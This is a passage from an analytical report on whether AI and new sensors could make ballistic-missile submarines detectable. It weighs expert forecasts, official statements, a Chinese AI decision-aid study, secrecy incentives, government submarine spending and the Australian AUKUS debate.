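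Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and a co-author reach a similar view in an interview summarised by Rodriguez. They expect AI to improve targeting but think physics and countermeasures will severely limit its ability to undermine a second strike.

Some forecasters still expect submarines to lose their stealth. Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's, University of London, writes that the submarine will remain a formidable weapon but will no longer move unseen. Armed Forces Press (2025) repeats a forecast that the oceans may become as transparent to sensors as the skies by the 2030s. The forum post *ai and isr* argues that submarines, silos and mobile launchers are all affected in the same way because AI is very good at finding things. This argument overlooks the difference between air and water, since a satellite that can photograph a truck cannot photograph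 a submarine 200 metres down.

Mackenzie Eaglen of the American Enterprise Institute makes a more modest prediction. She told O'Connor that growing fleets of underwater drones will make the seabed more transparent over time, and that the United States should also use drones to protect its large crewed vessels. A more transparent seabed would matter most in shallow water, and SSBNs could still stay hidden in the deep ocean.

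The Hoover Institution takes a middle position. It suggests that drones, quantum sensors and seabed sensors might revolutionise submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s, but expects the contest between hiding submarines and finding them to continue for decades.

### What officials have said

American officials have consistently described their boats as safe. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review found no known, credible near-term threat to SSBNs on patrol, and the 2022 review still treated them as the most survivable part of the US nuclear force. Both assessments cover the present or near future, so they do not contradict a forecast for the 2050s.

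The British government judged in its 2006 white paper on replacing its Trident submarines that a radical breakthrough in detecting submarines was unlikely. Twenty years later, the Atlantic Bastion programme, which is partly meant to protect British SSBNs, suggests that the government sees more need to guard them, at least near home.

Officials have better data than outside analysts, including recordings of real submarines. They also have a strong reason to express confidence, since public doubt about SSBNs would weaken their government's deterrent. Their statements are therefore useful mainly if they change. A future review that no longer called SSBNs survivable would be much stronger evidence than one that repeated the claim.

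American testimony about China describes a more limited kind of transparency. Brookes (2026), a rear admiral in the US Navy, told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that China is linking sensors in the air, on the surface and on the seabed to control key sea areas and force foreign submarines to withdraw. He added that Chinese military academics worry about American surveillance detecting Chinese submarines leaving port. Horowitz (2026), a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told the same commission that China's "Transparent Ocean" plan is ambitious but that China does not yet have the capacity to carry it out. Neither described a system that could find American SSBNs across the Pacific.

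### Whether opinion has shifted

None of the forecasters in the table is known to have changed sides. In 2024, Clark's view of quieting was much the same as in 2015. The forecasts seem to shift from pessimism before 2022 to scepticism in 2025 and 2026, but Cote and Friedman were already sceptical in 2019, and Baker and Stupples are recent pessimists.

The kind of evidence has changed more than the balance of opinion. The recent sceptical studies by Stefanick and Sanchez, published in academic journals, calculate what particular sensors could do, while most recent pessimistic claims come from short articles about technological trends. News reports add to the impression of rapid change, though according to The Guardian, many of the announcements about submarine detection are speculative and most come from China.

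The sceptics are not fully independent of one another either. Stefanick and Jones belong to the same research centre at Brookings, and Cote and Sanchez have both worked in MIT's Security Studies Program. Their four forecasts are weaker evidence than four from separate groups would be, although Stefanick and Sanchez give calculations that others can check.

Different time horizons explain only part of the disagreement. If the chance of a breakthrough were the same every year, an 80 per cent chance between 2020 and 2055 would mean about 4.5 per cent a year and 68 per cent by 2045. Stefanick would reject the 2045 figure. His forecast is compatible with the ANU panel's only if most of the risk comes late in the period. If there were no chance of a breakthrough before 2045, the chance would have to be about 15 per cent a year over the following decade to reach 80 per cent. Sanchez's forecast of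 "highly unlikely" in the coming decades is even harder to reconcile with the panel's, unless the panel's looser definition of "transparent" explains the difference.

### The assumptions that separate the camps

The most important difference is over what the searcher has to achieve. Bradbury and colleagues treat the ability to detect submarines as enough, while Sanchez and Stefanick ask whether an attacker could remove a state's ability to retaliate. Both sides could be right if sensors detected many boats briefly but could not track a whole fleet.

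The forecasts also differ on who gains from better knowledge of the ocean. In the ANU model, better ocean modelling helps searchers. Friedman, writing for the same university eight months earlier, expected submarines to use this knowledge to operate where they are hard to find. Both effects are real, but a large ocean favours Friedman's view because a captain needs only one good hiding place and a searcher has to cover them all. In a small sea with few hiding places, the searcher may gain more.

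The forecasters also disagree about how to treat technologies that nobody has invented yet. Sanchez's approach works well for known sensors, because physics limits the signals they can use, but it cannot assign a probability to a signature nobody has thought of. The ANU panel tried to include such discoveries, but had to rely on judgement about whole fields of science. Its approach is in principle better suited to the 2050s, though its numbers are not good enough to settle the matter.

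The sceptics have the better case on American SSBNs in the open ocean over the next 20 years, because the technologies most likely to matter by then already exist in some form and their limits are fairly well understood. Their case is weaker for noisier boats in confined waters, and for the 2050s, when a discovery that neither side can foresee could have become a working system.

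## Weighing announced and secret breakthroughs

A navy that had found a way to detect submarines would have good reason to keep it secret, while a navy that had not might still benefit from claiming it had. The presence or absence of news reports about a breakthrough is therefore weak evidence of whether submarines have become detectable.

### Reasons to hide a breakthrough and reasons to advertise one

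A method of finding SSBNs is most valuable while the other side doesn't know about it. Once the other side finds out, it can move its patrols, build decoys or remove whatever made its boats detectable. But Green and Long point out in *Conceal or Reveal?* that in peacetime a state gains no political advantage from a capability its rivals don't know about. They argue that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they could duplicate it and doubt that the adversary can counter it.

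These conditions mostly favour keeping advances in submarine detection secret. If a navy revealed that it could detect one class of submarine by a tone the boats emit, their owner could remove the tone at the next refit. A method that relied on the submarine's size would be safer to reveal, since a refit can't change that.

China used to hide new weapons so that rivals would not respond to them, but now often displays them. War on the Rocks' *Selective Disclosure* gives the example of the DF-21D anti-ship missile, which China first paraded in 2015. The article adds that a well-chosen disclosure can make rivals doubt their own forces and waste money on the wrong response. A false or exaggerated claim could have the same effect. *China's Submarine Industrial Base* (Kirchberger 2023) says the Chinese government guards the technical secrets of its submarines, advertises breakthroughs, and routinely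 spreads disinformation about its progress in advanced weapons.

Some apparent announcements don't come from a government. Pekingnology's *Some Troubled Science Reporting at South China Morning Post* examines nine stories that the Hong Kong newspaper based on single papers in Chinese journals. In March 2025 the newspaper wrote that China had "unveiled" a device that could cut undersea cables at depths of up to 4,000 metres. The engineers had tested it in a tank, and had published their paper a month earlier in a minor journal that promised authors a decision within five working days. An analyst at an Australian think tank nevertheless read the "very public unveiling" as a strategic message from Beijing.

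### What to ask about an announcement

The table lists eight questions to ask about any claim that someone can find submarines. The last column applies them to a Chinese study from August 2025, using accounts from DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025), Army Recognition's *China Claims Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough Threatening the Stealth of US Nuclear Submarines* and National Security Journal's *Is the Stealth Submarine Era Over?*.

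| Question | Why it matters | Answer in the three accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Which signature? | Each fades with distance in its own way | Mainly sound, combined with radar and water data |
| At what range? | Halving the range quadruples the fixed sensors needed | Not given |
| At what depth and speed? | A slow, deep boat is quieter and leaves almost no surface trace | Not given |
| In what sea conditions? | 20 dB more noise can cut the range to a tenth | Not given |
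| With how many false alarms? | Someone has to check each one | Not given |
| Over what area per hour? | This decides how many searchers an ocean needs | Not given |
| In simulation or at sea? | A simulation contains only the problems its designers put in | Simulation |
| Against what target? | Public noise estimates for submarines span 75 dB | "Stealthy" or "quiet" submarines, with no noise level |

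A claim can include good answers to several of these questions and still provide little evidence about SSBNs. The Strategist describes an MIT listening system that uses sound trapped between layers of the ocean or its boundaries. The system detected quiet diesel-electric surface ships over an area about 200 kilometres across, so its signature, range and area are known, but the targets were not submarines. If trapped sound spreads only horizontally after the first kilometre, a target 20 dB quieter than one audible out to 100 kilometres would be audible only out to 1 kilometre.

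### The study that gave submarines a 5 per cent chance

The Chinese study, whose lead author was Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, was published in *Electronics Optics & Control*. It became world news in September, when Chen reported in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* that only one submarine in 20 would escape detection and attack. The newspaper's subheading reversed this, describing a system that could stop "one in 20" from escaping.

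The system is a decision aid for submarine hunters, not a new kind of sensor. It combines data from sonobuoys dropped by helicopters, underwater sensors and radar with measurements of the water's temperature and saltiness, then advises the crew where to search, how to set the sensors, and what to do if the submarine zigzags, goes silent or releases decoys. An earlier paper in the same journal, *Requirements of Anti-submarine Decision Aid System for Shipborne Helicopter* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023), described what such an aid should do for shipborne helicopters.

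The news accounts differ on what the 95 per cent figure measures. According to DW, the system located the target in about 95 per cent of computer simulations. Army Recognition calls the figure a success rate in identifying targets, and Chen's version includes the attack. If 95 per cent were the success rate for each of the six steps of an attack, about 26 per cent of submarines would escape, compared with 5 per cent if it were the success rate for the whole attack.

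Where the search starts matters even more. Helicopters usually search where something else has already reported a submarine. An hour after a contact, a boat moving at 5 knots could be anywhere within about 270 square kilometres. Searching a patrol area of 10 million square kilometres equally thoroughly would take about 37,000 times as much work. If the simulated helicopters began with a recent contact, as seems likely, we can learn almost nothing from the result about finding an SSBN in an ocean.

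Paul Schmitt, a naval warfare expert affiliated with the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could help submarine hunters evaluate data from many sensors, but that a fully networked system currently seemed optimistic. Erickson's *Statement for the Record* (2026) finds that China is building layered detection inside the First Island Chain but that its abilities remain much more limited beyond the chain. A decision aid could improve the hunt near China's coast, where helicopters and sensors are plentiful, but neither it nor the drone-mounted magnetometer of April 2025 has been publicly shown to find a submarine at sea.

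### How long the American lead stayed secret

The American lead in passive sonar, which began with the seabed arrays of the 1950s, is the best guide to how much a navy can hide. John Walker, the navy communications specialist who led the Walker spy ring, began selling secrets to Moscow in late 1967. In the usual account, the Soviet Navy learned from his material how easily the Americans were tracking its submarines, and then made quieting them a priority.

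The dates fit this account but don't prove it. Robert Morse's 1965 testimony shows that the Navy already expected the Soviets to catch up eventually, so Walker may only have sped up a change that would have come anyway.

Whatever Walker's exact role was, the timing shows that a navy can go on benefiting from a breakthrough long after its adversary finds out. If the Soviets learned the extent of the problem from him, the secret lasted about 12 years. But their first truly quiet nuclear submarines arrived only in the mid-1980s, so the Americans kept much of their advantage for another 17 years or so while Soviet designers developed and built new boats.

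Outsiders took even longer to understand how exposed the Soviet boats had been. If a navy had made a similar breakthrough in 2015, on the same timetable its adversary would find out in about 2027 and the public much later. However, the American lead was never completely hidden. Congress discussed it in open hearings in the 1960s, and the secret was mainly how large it was.

Other secrets have lasted about as long. The War Zone's *China Tested An AI-Controlled Submarine-Hunting Underwater Drone A Decade Ago* describes a drone that China may have tested in the Taiwan Strait in 2010. News of it came out only about ten years later, when China partly declassified the research. The story also came through the South China Morning Post, so it is better evidence of the delay than of how well the drone worked.

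### How the US Navy looks for its own weaknesses

The United States also runs a secret programme to find out how an adversary might detect its SSBNs. By 1968 a task force of the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, had concluded that there were too few data to say whether the boats would survive. Until that year, orders for SSBNs in the Atlantic had ranked staying undetected third, behind receiving messages and being ready to fire. New orders then put staying undetected first, according to Rozmus in *SSBN Security*.

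John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, proposed a separate budget for SSBN survivability in 1968. He feared that people working on both hunting and hiding submarines might neglect one of the two. The Navy gave the technical lead to the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University. *APL's Submarine Security Program*, by Holmboe and Seymour, says the laboratory was told to leave "no stone unturned", to worry little about cost, and to consider anything the laws of physics allowed, whether or not spies had seen the Soviets trying it.

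For each possible signature, the laboratory estimates its strength and identifies what nobody yet understands about it. It then builds models and usually tests them at sea with real submarines. If the threat is feasible, the Navy changes its tactics or modifies the boats. If not, the team records the result and may return to it later. Many ideas now in the news are not new to this programme. It flew magnetic instruments on a patrol aircraft in 1974, and by 1992 it had towed a superconducting gradiometer, a forerunner of today's "quantum" magnetic sensors.

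The programme found weaknesses. Rozmus, who helped set it up, lists particular tones in the boats' noise, brief sounds, the way crews raised periscopes and masts, and contaminants left in the wake, and says the Navy found a countermeasure for each. For years, though, the analysts considered only a surprise attack. When they studied a long conventional war in 1985 and 1986, they found potentially serious weaknesses in how the fleet operated, and these findings led to new procedures.

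The programme also missed Walker, who Rozmus writes worked for three years in the submarine operations centre in Norfolk. Rozmus says the programme "completely overlooked" what a spy with top-secret data on SSBN operations could do. This admission is more informative than the programme's successes, because both accounts come from people who worked on it and had every reason to present it well.

The programme is still running, and HigherGov's *SSBN Security Technology Program* shows its budget rising from $30.7 million in 2014 to a requested $63.3 million in 2026, not adjusted for inflation. The increase could reflect a new worry, but the budget line also pays for work on attack submarines and undersea cables, and the details are classified. In 2026 the Navy also launched an initiative on uncrewed systems and autonomy that could protect its SSBNs, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy launches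 next-gen undersea security initiative*.

### How far an announcement or a silence should move a reader

Bayes' rule gives a way to estimate how much a piece of news should change someone's mind:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the news if the claim is true / chance of the news if it is false).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that some navy can already find most American SSBNs at sea. The odds are then 0.02/0.98, or 1 to 49. The numbers in the table below are illustrative.

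| What happens in a year | Chance if the navy can find them | Chance if it cannot | Reader's new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The press reports a promising simulation | 60% | 50% | 2.4% |
| No such report | 40% | 50% | 1.6% |
| Outsiders confirm a successful test on a quiet submarine in the open ocean | 5% | 0.1% | 51% |
| No such test | 95% | 99.9% | 1.9% |

The simulation is very weak evidence that a navy can find missile submarines, because engineers would publish such papers whether or not one could. The confirmed test is strong evidence because a navy without the ability could hardly ever pass, even though a navy with it would rarely allow such a test. Silence is weak evidence either way because both kinds of navy are usually silent.

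A reader who thinks a navy with a real breakthrough would stop its engineers from publishing could reasonably worry less after reading about a simulation. If the chance of such a report appearing were 20 per cent with a breakthrough and 50 per cent without one, the reader's estimate of the probability of a breakthrough would fall from 2 to 0.8 per cent.

Repeated coverage of a single result can also mislead. Five independent reports like the one in the first row would raise the estimate to 4.8 per cent, but five articles about the same Chinese paper, as in the coverage of the 5 per cent study, count as only one report.

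### What no secret programme can change

A classified sensor has to detect the same signals as a public one. At 1 kilometre, a large SSBN changes gravity by less than a 0.002-millimetre rise in sea level would, so the movement of the surrounding water would hide the submarine's signal from even a perfect gravity sensor. Seawater also absorbs a laser's light on the way to a boat at 500 metres and back, whether or not the laser is secret.

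Anti-neutrinos are a more interesting case because a submarine's reactor emits them constantly and no shield can stop them. The Strategist reports that the campaign group British Pugwash listed them in 2016 among the signals that may merit further study. But nearly all of them would also pass through a detector without registering. A 1,000-tonne detector 10 kilometres from a 100-megawatt reactor would register about one a day, and a boat moving at 5 knots would be out of range in just over two hours.

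A large detection system would also be hard for a navy to keep secret, because other countries would notice the ships laying tens of thousands of sensors across an ocean. Stefanick expects a serious campaign against American SSBNs to require enormous military spending and still have a highly uncertain result. A government could hide the purpose of some of that spending, but it probably couldn't hide all of the ships, aircraft and sensors it bought.

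Smaller secrets are physically possible. A navy could have software that extracts several more decibels from existing arrays, or know of a tone that every boat of one class emits. It could also better understand turbulent wakes, which no simple formula describes. Most of the weaknesses that the American programme found in its own boats were of this kind, and nobody outside it could have ruled them out in advance.

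Secretly learning where the boats are could matter more than any of these. Rozmus asks whether the fleet could operate safely if an adversary received every patrol order almost as soon as the Navy issued it. If such an order narrowed a boat's position from 10 million square kilometres to 100,000, the attacker would need only a hundredth as many sensors. A tenfold increase in detection range would have the same effect, but would require a better sensor.

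## Reading what governments spend on new submarines

Governments can keep their knowledge of submarine detection secret, but they cannot hide the building of a new submarine fleet. All six states with SSBNs are building or designing more of them, and some of these boats should still be in service in the 2080s. Because the governments buying them have the best secret information, the purchases may suggest that they expect the boats to stay hidden for that long, though a government with serious doubts might buy the same boats.

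### What the six states are building

| Programme | Boats | Cost | First boat ready | End of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Columbia class | 12 | about $126 billion | about 2030 | 2084 for the last boat |
| British Dreadnought class | 4 | £31 billion, plus £10 billion for overruns | early 2030s | from the mid-2050s |
| French third generation | 4 | no official total found | end of 2037 | about 2090 for the last boat (press estimate) |

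The 12 Columbia boats will replace 14 of the Ohio class. The US Navy needs ten boats free of long maintenance at any time, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025). Fewer boats are enough because the Columbia's reactor never needs refuelling, which cuts the midlife overhaul from about four years to two. The retirement date of 2084 comes from *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, Congress's audit office. The programme office still officially expects the first boat in March 2029. Gossrow reports that in April 2026 delivery was in danger of slipping beyond 2030, before the shipyard more than doubled its weekly output. In July the Navy awarded $76.6 billion in contracts for five more Columbia boats and nine attack submarines, according to Ceder's *Navy awards $76.6 billion for Virginia, Columbia-class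 submarines* (2026).

Britain announced its latest spending in the same month. The Royal Navy's *£8.4bn injection into Dreadnoughts to carry nuclear deterrent programme into 2030s* (2026) says the money will bring the first boat into service and the second to its sea trials. A defence ministry spokesperson told Janes, a defence publisher, that the £8.4 billion was already part of the programme's forecast cost. The budget in the table comes from Naval Technology's *UK adds £5.9bn to the Dreadnought SSBN programme*.

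The argument from long service lives applies poorly to Britain's Dreadnought boats. Under the government's 2025 defence review, quoted in UK Defence Journal's *Government again commits not to extend Dreadnought sub life*, they are due to leave service from the mid-2050s, after only about 25 years. Shephard Media's *Babcock wins UK Royal Navy's Dreadnought support contracts* gives a 35-year life, which would keep the first boat in service until the mid-2060s. The review's stated reason for ruling out an extension is the cost of keeping old submarines running, not fear of detection.

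France will receive its first new boat at the end of 2037 and another every five years, according to Naval Group's *SSBN 3G*, an interview with the programme's directors at the builder and the state procurement agency. The last boat would therefore arrive in about 2052. Army Recognition's *France's future SNLE 3G nuclear submarine enters full industrial construction at Cherbourg* estimates that it could serve until around 2090.

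Russia, China and India publish much less. Russia laid down two more boats of the improved Borei-A design in 2021. China is developing the Type 096 to follow its present class, and the Pentagon has estimated that Chinese SSBNs will serve for more than 30 years. India reportedly launched its fourth boat in 2024. Because these programmes lack reliable public costs and retirement dates, the argument rests mainly on evidence from the United States and France.

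### Why a government with doubts might still buy

Jobs are the most visible reason. When he announced the £8.4 billion, British prime minister Andy Burnham said that security was also about "who builds it, and who benefits from it". The Royal Navy counts 47,000 jobs in Britain's whole nuclear defence effort and expects 65,000 by 2030. The Dreadnought Alliance's *Major £8.4 billion investment advances UK nuclear deterrent and backs British industry* (2026) promises economic growth "in every postcode". The governing party had also guaranteed all four boats in its election manifesto, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Nuclear Enterprise 2025 Annual Update to Parliament* (2025).

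A government may also keep building because it could not easily start again. Only two American shipyards can build nuclear-powered ships, and the Congressional Research Service reports that about 70 per cent of critical submarine suppliers are the only source of what they make. GAO describes a shortage of experienced designers after some 25 years without a major new attack submarine design. If the United States stopped building SSBNs for a decade because it was unsure whether they could still hide in the 2060s, it might lose the ability to build them at all.

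Money already spent matters too. Britain had spent £17.4 billion of its £31 billion budget by March 2024, so finishing the boats within budget would cost another £13.6 billion. A government could rationally pay that for boats it would not have ordered at the full price.

The navies' own interests explain these purchases less than one might expect. The US Navy has made the Columbia class its top priority since 2013, and accepts that other ships may lose money and workers to it. Janes reports that Britain's four-year investment plan has £63.6 billion for nuclear forces, including attack submarines and warheads, and £18.0 billion for the rest of the navy. UK Defence Journal's *Nuclear to take up to quarter of British defence budget* describes the growing nuclear share. A navy that only wanted more ships could spend this money better, so the navies' willingness to give up other ships makes the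 purchases somewhat stronger evidence. But a navy may also want to keep the nuclear mission from going to another service.

The most important objection is that the alternatives may be worse. An attacker already knows the location of every missile silo and bomber base. A submarine that an attacker could find one week in ten might still be harder to destroy than a silo. Britain, which has no other nuclear weapons, would have to build a different system or give up its deterrent. Buying SSBNs therefore shows that a government prefers them to the alternatives, but not necessarily that it expects them to stay hidden.

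### How long the boats would have to stay hidden

A submarine that can hide for only part of its service life may still be worth the money. If the 12 Columbia boats enter service one a year from 2031 to 2042 and each serves 42 years, they would provide 504 boat-years of service, at a purchase price of about $250 million per boat-year.

| Year in which rivals can find the boats | Boat-years completed by then | Share of planned service | Price of each hidden boat-year |
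|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 504 | 100% | $250 million |
| 2060 | 282 | 56% | $450 million |
| 2050 | 162 | 32% | $780 million |

A government that expected transparent oceans in 2060 would pay nearly twice as much for each useful year. It might well accept that price for the part of its nuclear force it considered hardest to destroy. It could therefore believe the Australian panel's forecast for the 2050s and still order the boats.

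Governments also order these boats in stages. With the July contracts, the United States has ordered seven of the 12, and it plans to buy the other five between 2031 and 2035. France's November 2025 contract covers the construction of its first boat only. Both governments could still stop ordering boats if detection improved, so the planned end of service is a better guide to how long the boats could last than to what either government has already decided.

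Long lead times weaken the inference further. French planners began thinking about the new class before the last boat of the current one had entered service, and the programme formally began in February 2021. The basic choice therefore came before the latest advances in AI. However, all three Western governments committed more money between November 2025 and July 2026, when each could have cut its plans instead. This suggests they had not seen anything alarming enough to make them stop.

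### What a buyer knows about its rivals

A government can measure how much noise its own submarines make, and the United States has a secret programme that looks for weaknesses in its SSBNs. But a government can only estimate what a rival's sensors can detect, so its decision to build more SSBNs does not prove that they are safe. The Soviet Union went on building SSBNs through the 1970s while American submarines were trailing them. Even after it learned of the problem, it kept its SSBNs and responded with longer-range missiles, bastions and quieter designs.

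A country's purchases are also weak evidence about the safety of other countries' boats. Russia's new SSBNs suggest that Russia expects some of them to survive American anti-submarine forces, with the rest of its navy protecting them. They are little evidence of how well Russia can find American boats, which are quieter and have much more ocean to hide in. American purchases likewise reveal little about whether Chinese boats are safe.

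To judge whether a country thinks it can destroy another's SSBNs, one has to look at what it says and buys. Stefanick quotes an American naval strategist, Bradford Dismukes, who wrote in 2020 that the US Navy had let it be known that it was considering attacks on Russian SSBNs in their bastions. In 2018 the head of US Pacific Command told Congress that China's armed SSBNs "must be countered", though this could also mean missile defence. Admirals would be less likely to propose such attacks if they thought them hopeless, but they may also make these statements to worry an adversary.

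### More telling evidence at the margin

Nearly any nuclear power with SSBNs would want to replace them, so replacing them is weak evidence about whether a government expects its submarines to stay hidden. Its choices about how to protect the boats, how many weapons to put on them and how much to spend on hunting other countries' submarines can be stronger evidence.

Russia and China commit ships, aircraft and attack submarines to guarding their bastions, and Stefanick expects this to continue for the next 20 years. They would hardly do so if they trusted their missile submarines to stay hidden on their own. The United States sends its SSBNs out almost unprotected, which is better evidence of its confidence in them than the Columbia programme is. Britain is starting to spend more on protection, but the £90 million for Atlantic Net is only about 1 per cent of the latest Dreadnought funding.

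**Stealth.** The French boats will have a new acoustic coating, a weaker magnetic signature and better sonar. France evidently takes the threat of better sensors seriously and thinks it can still do something about it. It would have little reason to pay for a better coating if it thought detection was inevitable or saw no threat. Spending on decoys could be equally informative, but navies publish little about it.

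The clearest sign that a government had lost confidence in its submarines would be moving warheads off them. The United States keeps a larger share of its warheads on submarines than Russia or China does, and China's share is only about 12 per cent. This fits the difference in how exposed their boats are, though China's longstanding reliance on land-based missiles partly explains its low share.

The American government said openly in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that it would continue to hedge in case better anti-submarine warfare made SSBNs less survivable. But several recent decisions weaken that hedge. In 2025, for example, Congress provided $62 million to convert launch tubes on Ohio-class boats to take additional missiles. The Navy had closed four of the 24 tubes on each boat because of treaty limits. Using them again would put more missiles on the same number of boats, so losing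 any one boat would be more serious.

The Navy plans to put a new nuclear cruise missile on Virginia-class attack submarines by 2034. Programme officials expect it to cost $15 billion to $20 billion, though GAO warns that this early estimate will probably change. The missile would be a limited hedge against better detection, because it would still depend on submarines staying hidden. It would spread nuclear weapons over more boats, which would make a disarming strike harder if an attacker could find some submarines but not all. The Navy also plans to keep up to five Ohio-class boats in service longer, as insurance against late deliveries rather than detection.

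France is strengthening its nuclear forces more broadly. In a speech at the French submarine base, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*, President Macron (2026) announced more warheads and said that nuclear-armed aircraft could disperse across Europe. His reasons were better enemy defences, the rise of regional powers, possible cooperation between adversaries and the spread of nuclear weapons. He compared the dispersal of the aircraft to the way SSBNs disappear into the ocean and did not mention any threat to submarines, but his silence proves little because a president would be unlikely to admit such a threat in public. The French Ministry of Armed Forces' *La dissuasion nucléaire française* is more useful evidence. It describes plans to renew both the submarine and the air forces around 2035, with no sign of one replacing the other.

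Britain may soon make a decision that provides better evidence than its present programme. Its defence review recommended that the government start defining the "post-Dreadnought nuclear deterrent" during the current Parliament. That wording leaves open whether the successor will be a submarine, and almost no money has been spent on it yet. Choosing to build another class of SSBNs would therefore reflect current expectations better than finishing boats that are already half paid for, although the shipyards would still have a strong interest in that choice.

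A government that expected to find enemy SSBNs soon would have reason to buy the forces needed to follow and sink them. American programmes show little urgency. GAO reports that the first ship in a new class designed to tow long listening arrays has been delayed four years, to July 2031, and that its functional design was only about 20 per cent complete in January 2026. The US Navy has postponed buying its next class of attack submarine from 2035 to 2040, and shipyards are building its Virginia-class boats at half the planned rate of two a year. According to a French Senate document, France's 2026 military planning bill leaves the future of large, long-endurance underwater drones unclear.

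Tight budgets, design problems and a lack of workers explain most of these delays, so the delays don't prove that the governments expect submarine hunting to fail. A secret improvement in software might also require few new ships. But the delays are evidence against the idea that the United States is rushing to exploit a breakthrough it has already made.

### How far the spending should move an estimate

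Bayes' rule can turn these objections into a rough number. Suppose a government that expects its SSBNs to stay hidden has a 95 per cent chance of continuing with new ones, and one that expects rivals to find them still has a 60 per cent chance, for the reasons above. Suppose also that a government would have an 80 per cent chance of foreseeing a breakthrough if it came within the next ten years, but only a 30 per cent chance if it came by 2060, and a 5 per cent chance of fearing one that never came. The starting estimates in the table are only examples.

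| Claim about one country's SSBNs | Estimate before | If the government keeps buying | If it cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can find them by 2036 | 5% | 3.6% | 20% |
| Rivals can find them by 2060 | 20% | 18% | 36% |

Governments' continued buying of new submarines reduces the near-term estimate by more than a quarter. It barely changes the estimate for 2060, because even the best-informed government cannot foresee most of what engineers will invent by then. A cancellation would be much more informative, unless a budget crisis or a disarmament agreement explained it.

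Adding up the purchases of six states would exaggerate the evidence. Britain uses American missiles, shares the design of its missile compartment with the United States and receives American technical help, so its choice is not independent of the American one. Russia and China rely partly on bastions, so their purchases are weaker evidence about whether a submarine can hide on its own. The American decision to keep sending SSBNs out alone, carrying so many of the country's warheads, deserves more weight than the price of the boats.

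## Applying the tests to Australia's AUKUS submarines

Australia is buying nuclear-powered attack submarines (SSNs), not SSBNs, at a cost of up to A$368 billion. It has no nuclear weapons, and the submarines will carry only conventional ones. Critics have cited the Australian National University (ANU) forecast about SSBNs to question how long these boats will be able to hide.

### What Australia is buying

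Australia, Britain and the United States announced the AUKUS pact in September 2021 and a detailed plan in March 2023. Australia would buy three Virginia-class SSNs from the United States, and possibly two more, then build eight boats of a new class, the SSN-AUKUS, in Adelaide. In May 2026 the government changed the first part of the plan. According to the United States Studies Centre's *AUKUS revised timeline comparison*, all three Virginias will now come from boats already in American service, although one was originally expected to be new. Knott and Visentin (2026), in *Marles flags savings on downgraded AUKUS sub*, report that experts warn the third boat will be less capable and have a shorter life than the one first planned.

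Australia is due to receive its first Virginia-class submarine in 2032 and its first Australian-built boat in the early 2040s. In October 2026 the defence minister, Richard Marles, said the programme was on track (The Jakarta Post, *AUKUS on track for Australia subs in early 2030s, Marles says*, 2026). Four American nuclear-powered attack submarines will start operating in rotation from a base near Perth in 2027 (Space War, *US submarine group to arrive in Australia this year*).

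The A$368 billion figure is the top of a range that starts at A$268 billion. The Australian Submarine Agency's *Agency Overview* (2026) puts the cost for the decade from 2023 at A$53 billion to A$63 billion and says the total will stay unknown until the partners settle the design and the contracts. By May 2026, Australia had paid US$2 billion towards American submarine production and £469 million towards British work, according to the agency's *Budget Estimates June 2026* (2026).

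### How a forecast about SSBNs became an argument about SSNs

The ANU panel published its study in 2020, before AUKUS existed. In *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?*, panel member Williams describes the subject as nuclear deterrence at sea and cautions that what becomes true in one region may not be true in another.

Roger Bradbury, who led the study, applied it to Australia's new submarines in Defence Connect's *Q & A*, an interview from soon after the AUKUS announcement. He said the oceans would not become transparent in the 2030s or 2040s but probably would by the 2050s. He compared submarines to battleships, which relied on one great advantage and quickly became obsolete once they lost it. He still said "We have to have these submarines," because they would be extremely effective until the oceans became transparent.

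Bradbury also made the forecast sound stronger than it was. In the interview, he used "transparent" to mean being able to track any large submarine from its home port to its patrol area and back. The study's definition required only enough detail to detect large, unusual objects, so the study's estimate does not apply to his definition.

One of Bradbury's examples was the neutrinos that a submarine's reactor emits. He said that scientists had recently located a reactor from about 20 kilometres away with a detector the size of a shipping container. At the rate given earlier for a 1,000-tonne detector, a 20-tonne one would register about one neutrino from a submarine's reactor every 200 days at that distance. Bradbury said that tracking submarines this way was more than 20 years off.

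In March 2023 Bradbury and three colleagues wrote in The Conversation that submarines might become "billion-dollar coffins", now the debate's best-known phrase. In the same article, *Progress in detection tech could render submarines useless by the 2050s*, they wrote that Australia would have only a "brief window" between its first home-built boat and transparent oceans. They advised building the submarines faster rather than cancelling them.

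The Guardian's *Billion-dollar coffins?* (2025) brought the argument to a wider audience. Anne-Marie Grisogono, another member of the panel, told the newspaper that the chance of the oceans becoming transparent at some time was "basically 100%". Like Jastrow's "when, not if" in the 1980s, her prediction has no deadline, so it can't be proven wrong. Her argument about cost is better. She expects a network of cheap sensors that would keep working even if many were lost, which would favour the side defending an area against expensive submarines. She also doubts that Australia needs SSNs unless it wants to join the United States in a larger regional war.

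Peter W. Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, took a more moderate view in the same article. He expects close surveillance of important sea lanes, such as those in the South China Sea, while the deepest waters stay unknown. He does not oppose AUKUS but asks how large a bet Australia wants to make on it.

### How the government, the navy and analysts reply

Marles told The Guardian that technologies for hiding submarines and for finding them were both advancing. Vice Admiral Mark Hammond, then chief of the navy, said he had been hearing about transparent oceans since he qualified in submarines 31 years earlier, and that "nothing's really changed". He added that land and air were already transparent, yet countries still built ships and aircraft.

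The comparison with ships is weak because a warship has missiles and guns to protect it from aircraft, while a submarine depends mostly on staying hidden. Hammond's long experience gives his view some weight, but the Cold War record showed that decades without a breakthrough are a poor guide to the 2050s.

Hammond had made a better argument a year earlier. A diesel-electric submarine, such as Australia's current Collins class, has to come near the surface regularly and raise a mast to draw in air for the engines that recharge its batteries. Hammond (2024) said that AI and better sensors made this more dangerous, while an SSN could stay deep for long periods. On this view, better detection is a reason to buy nuclear-powered boats.

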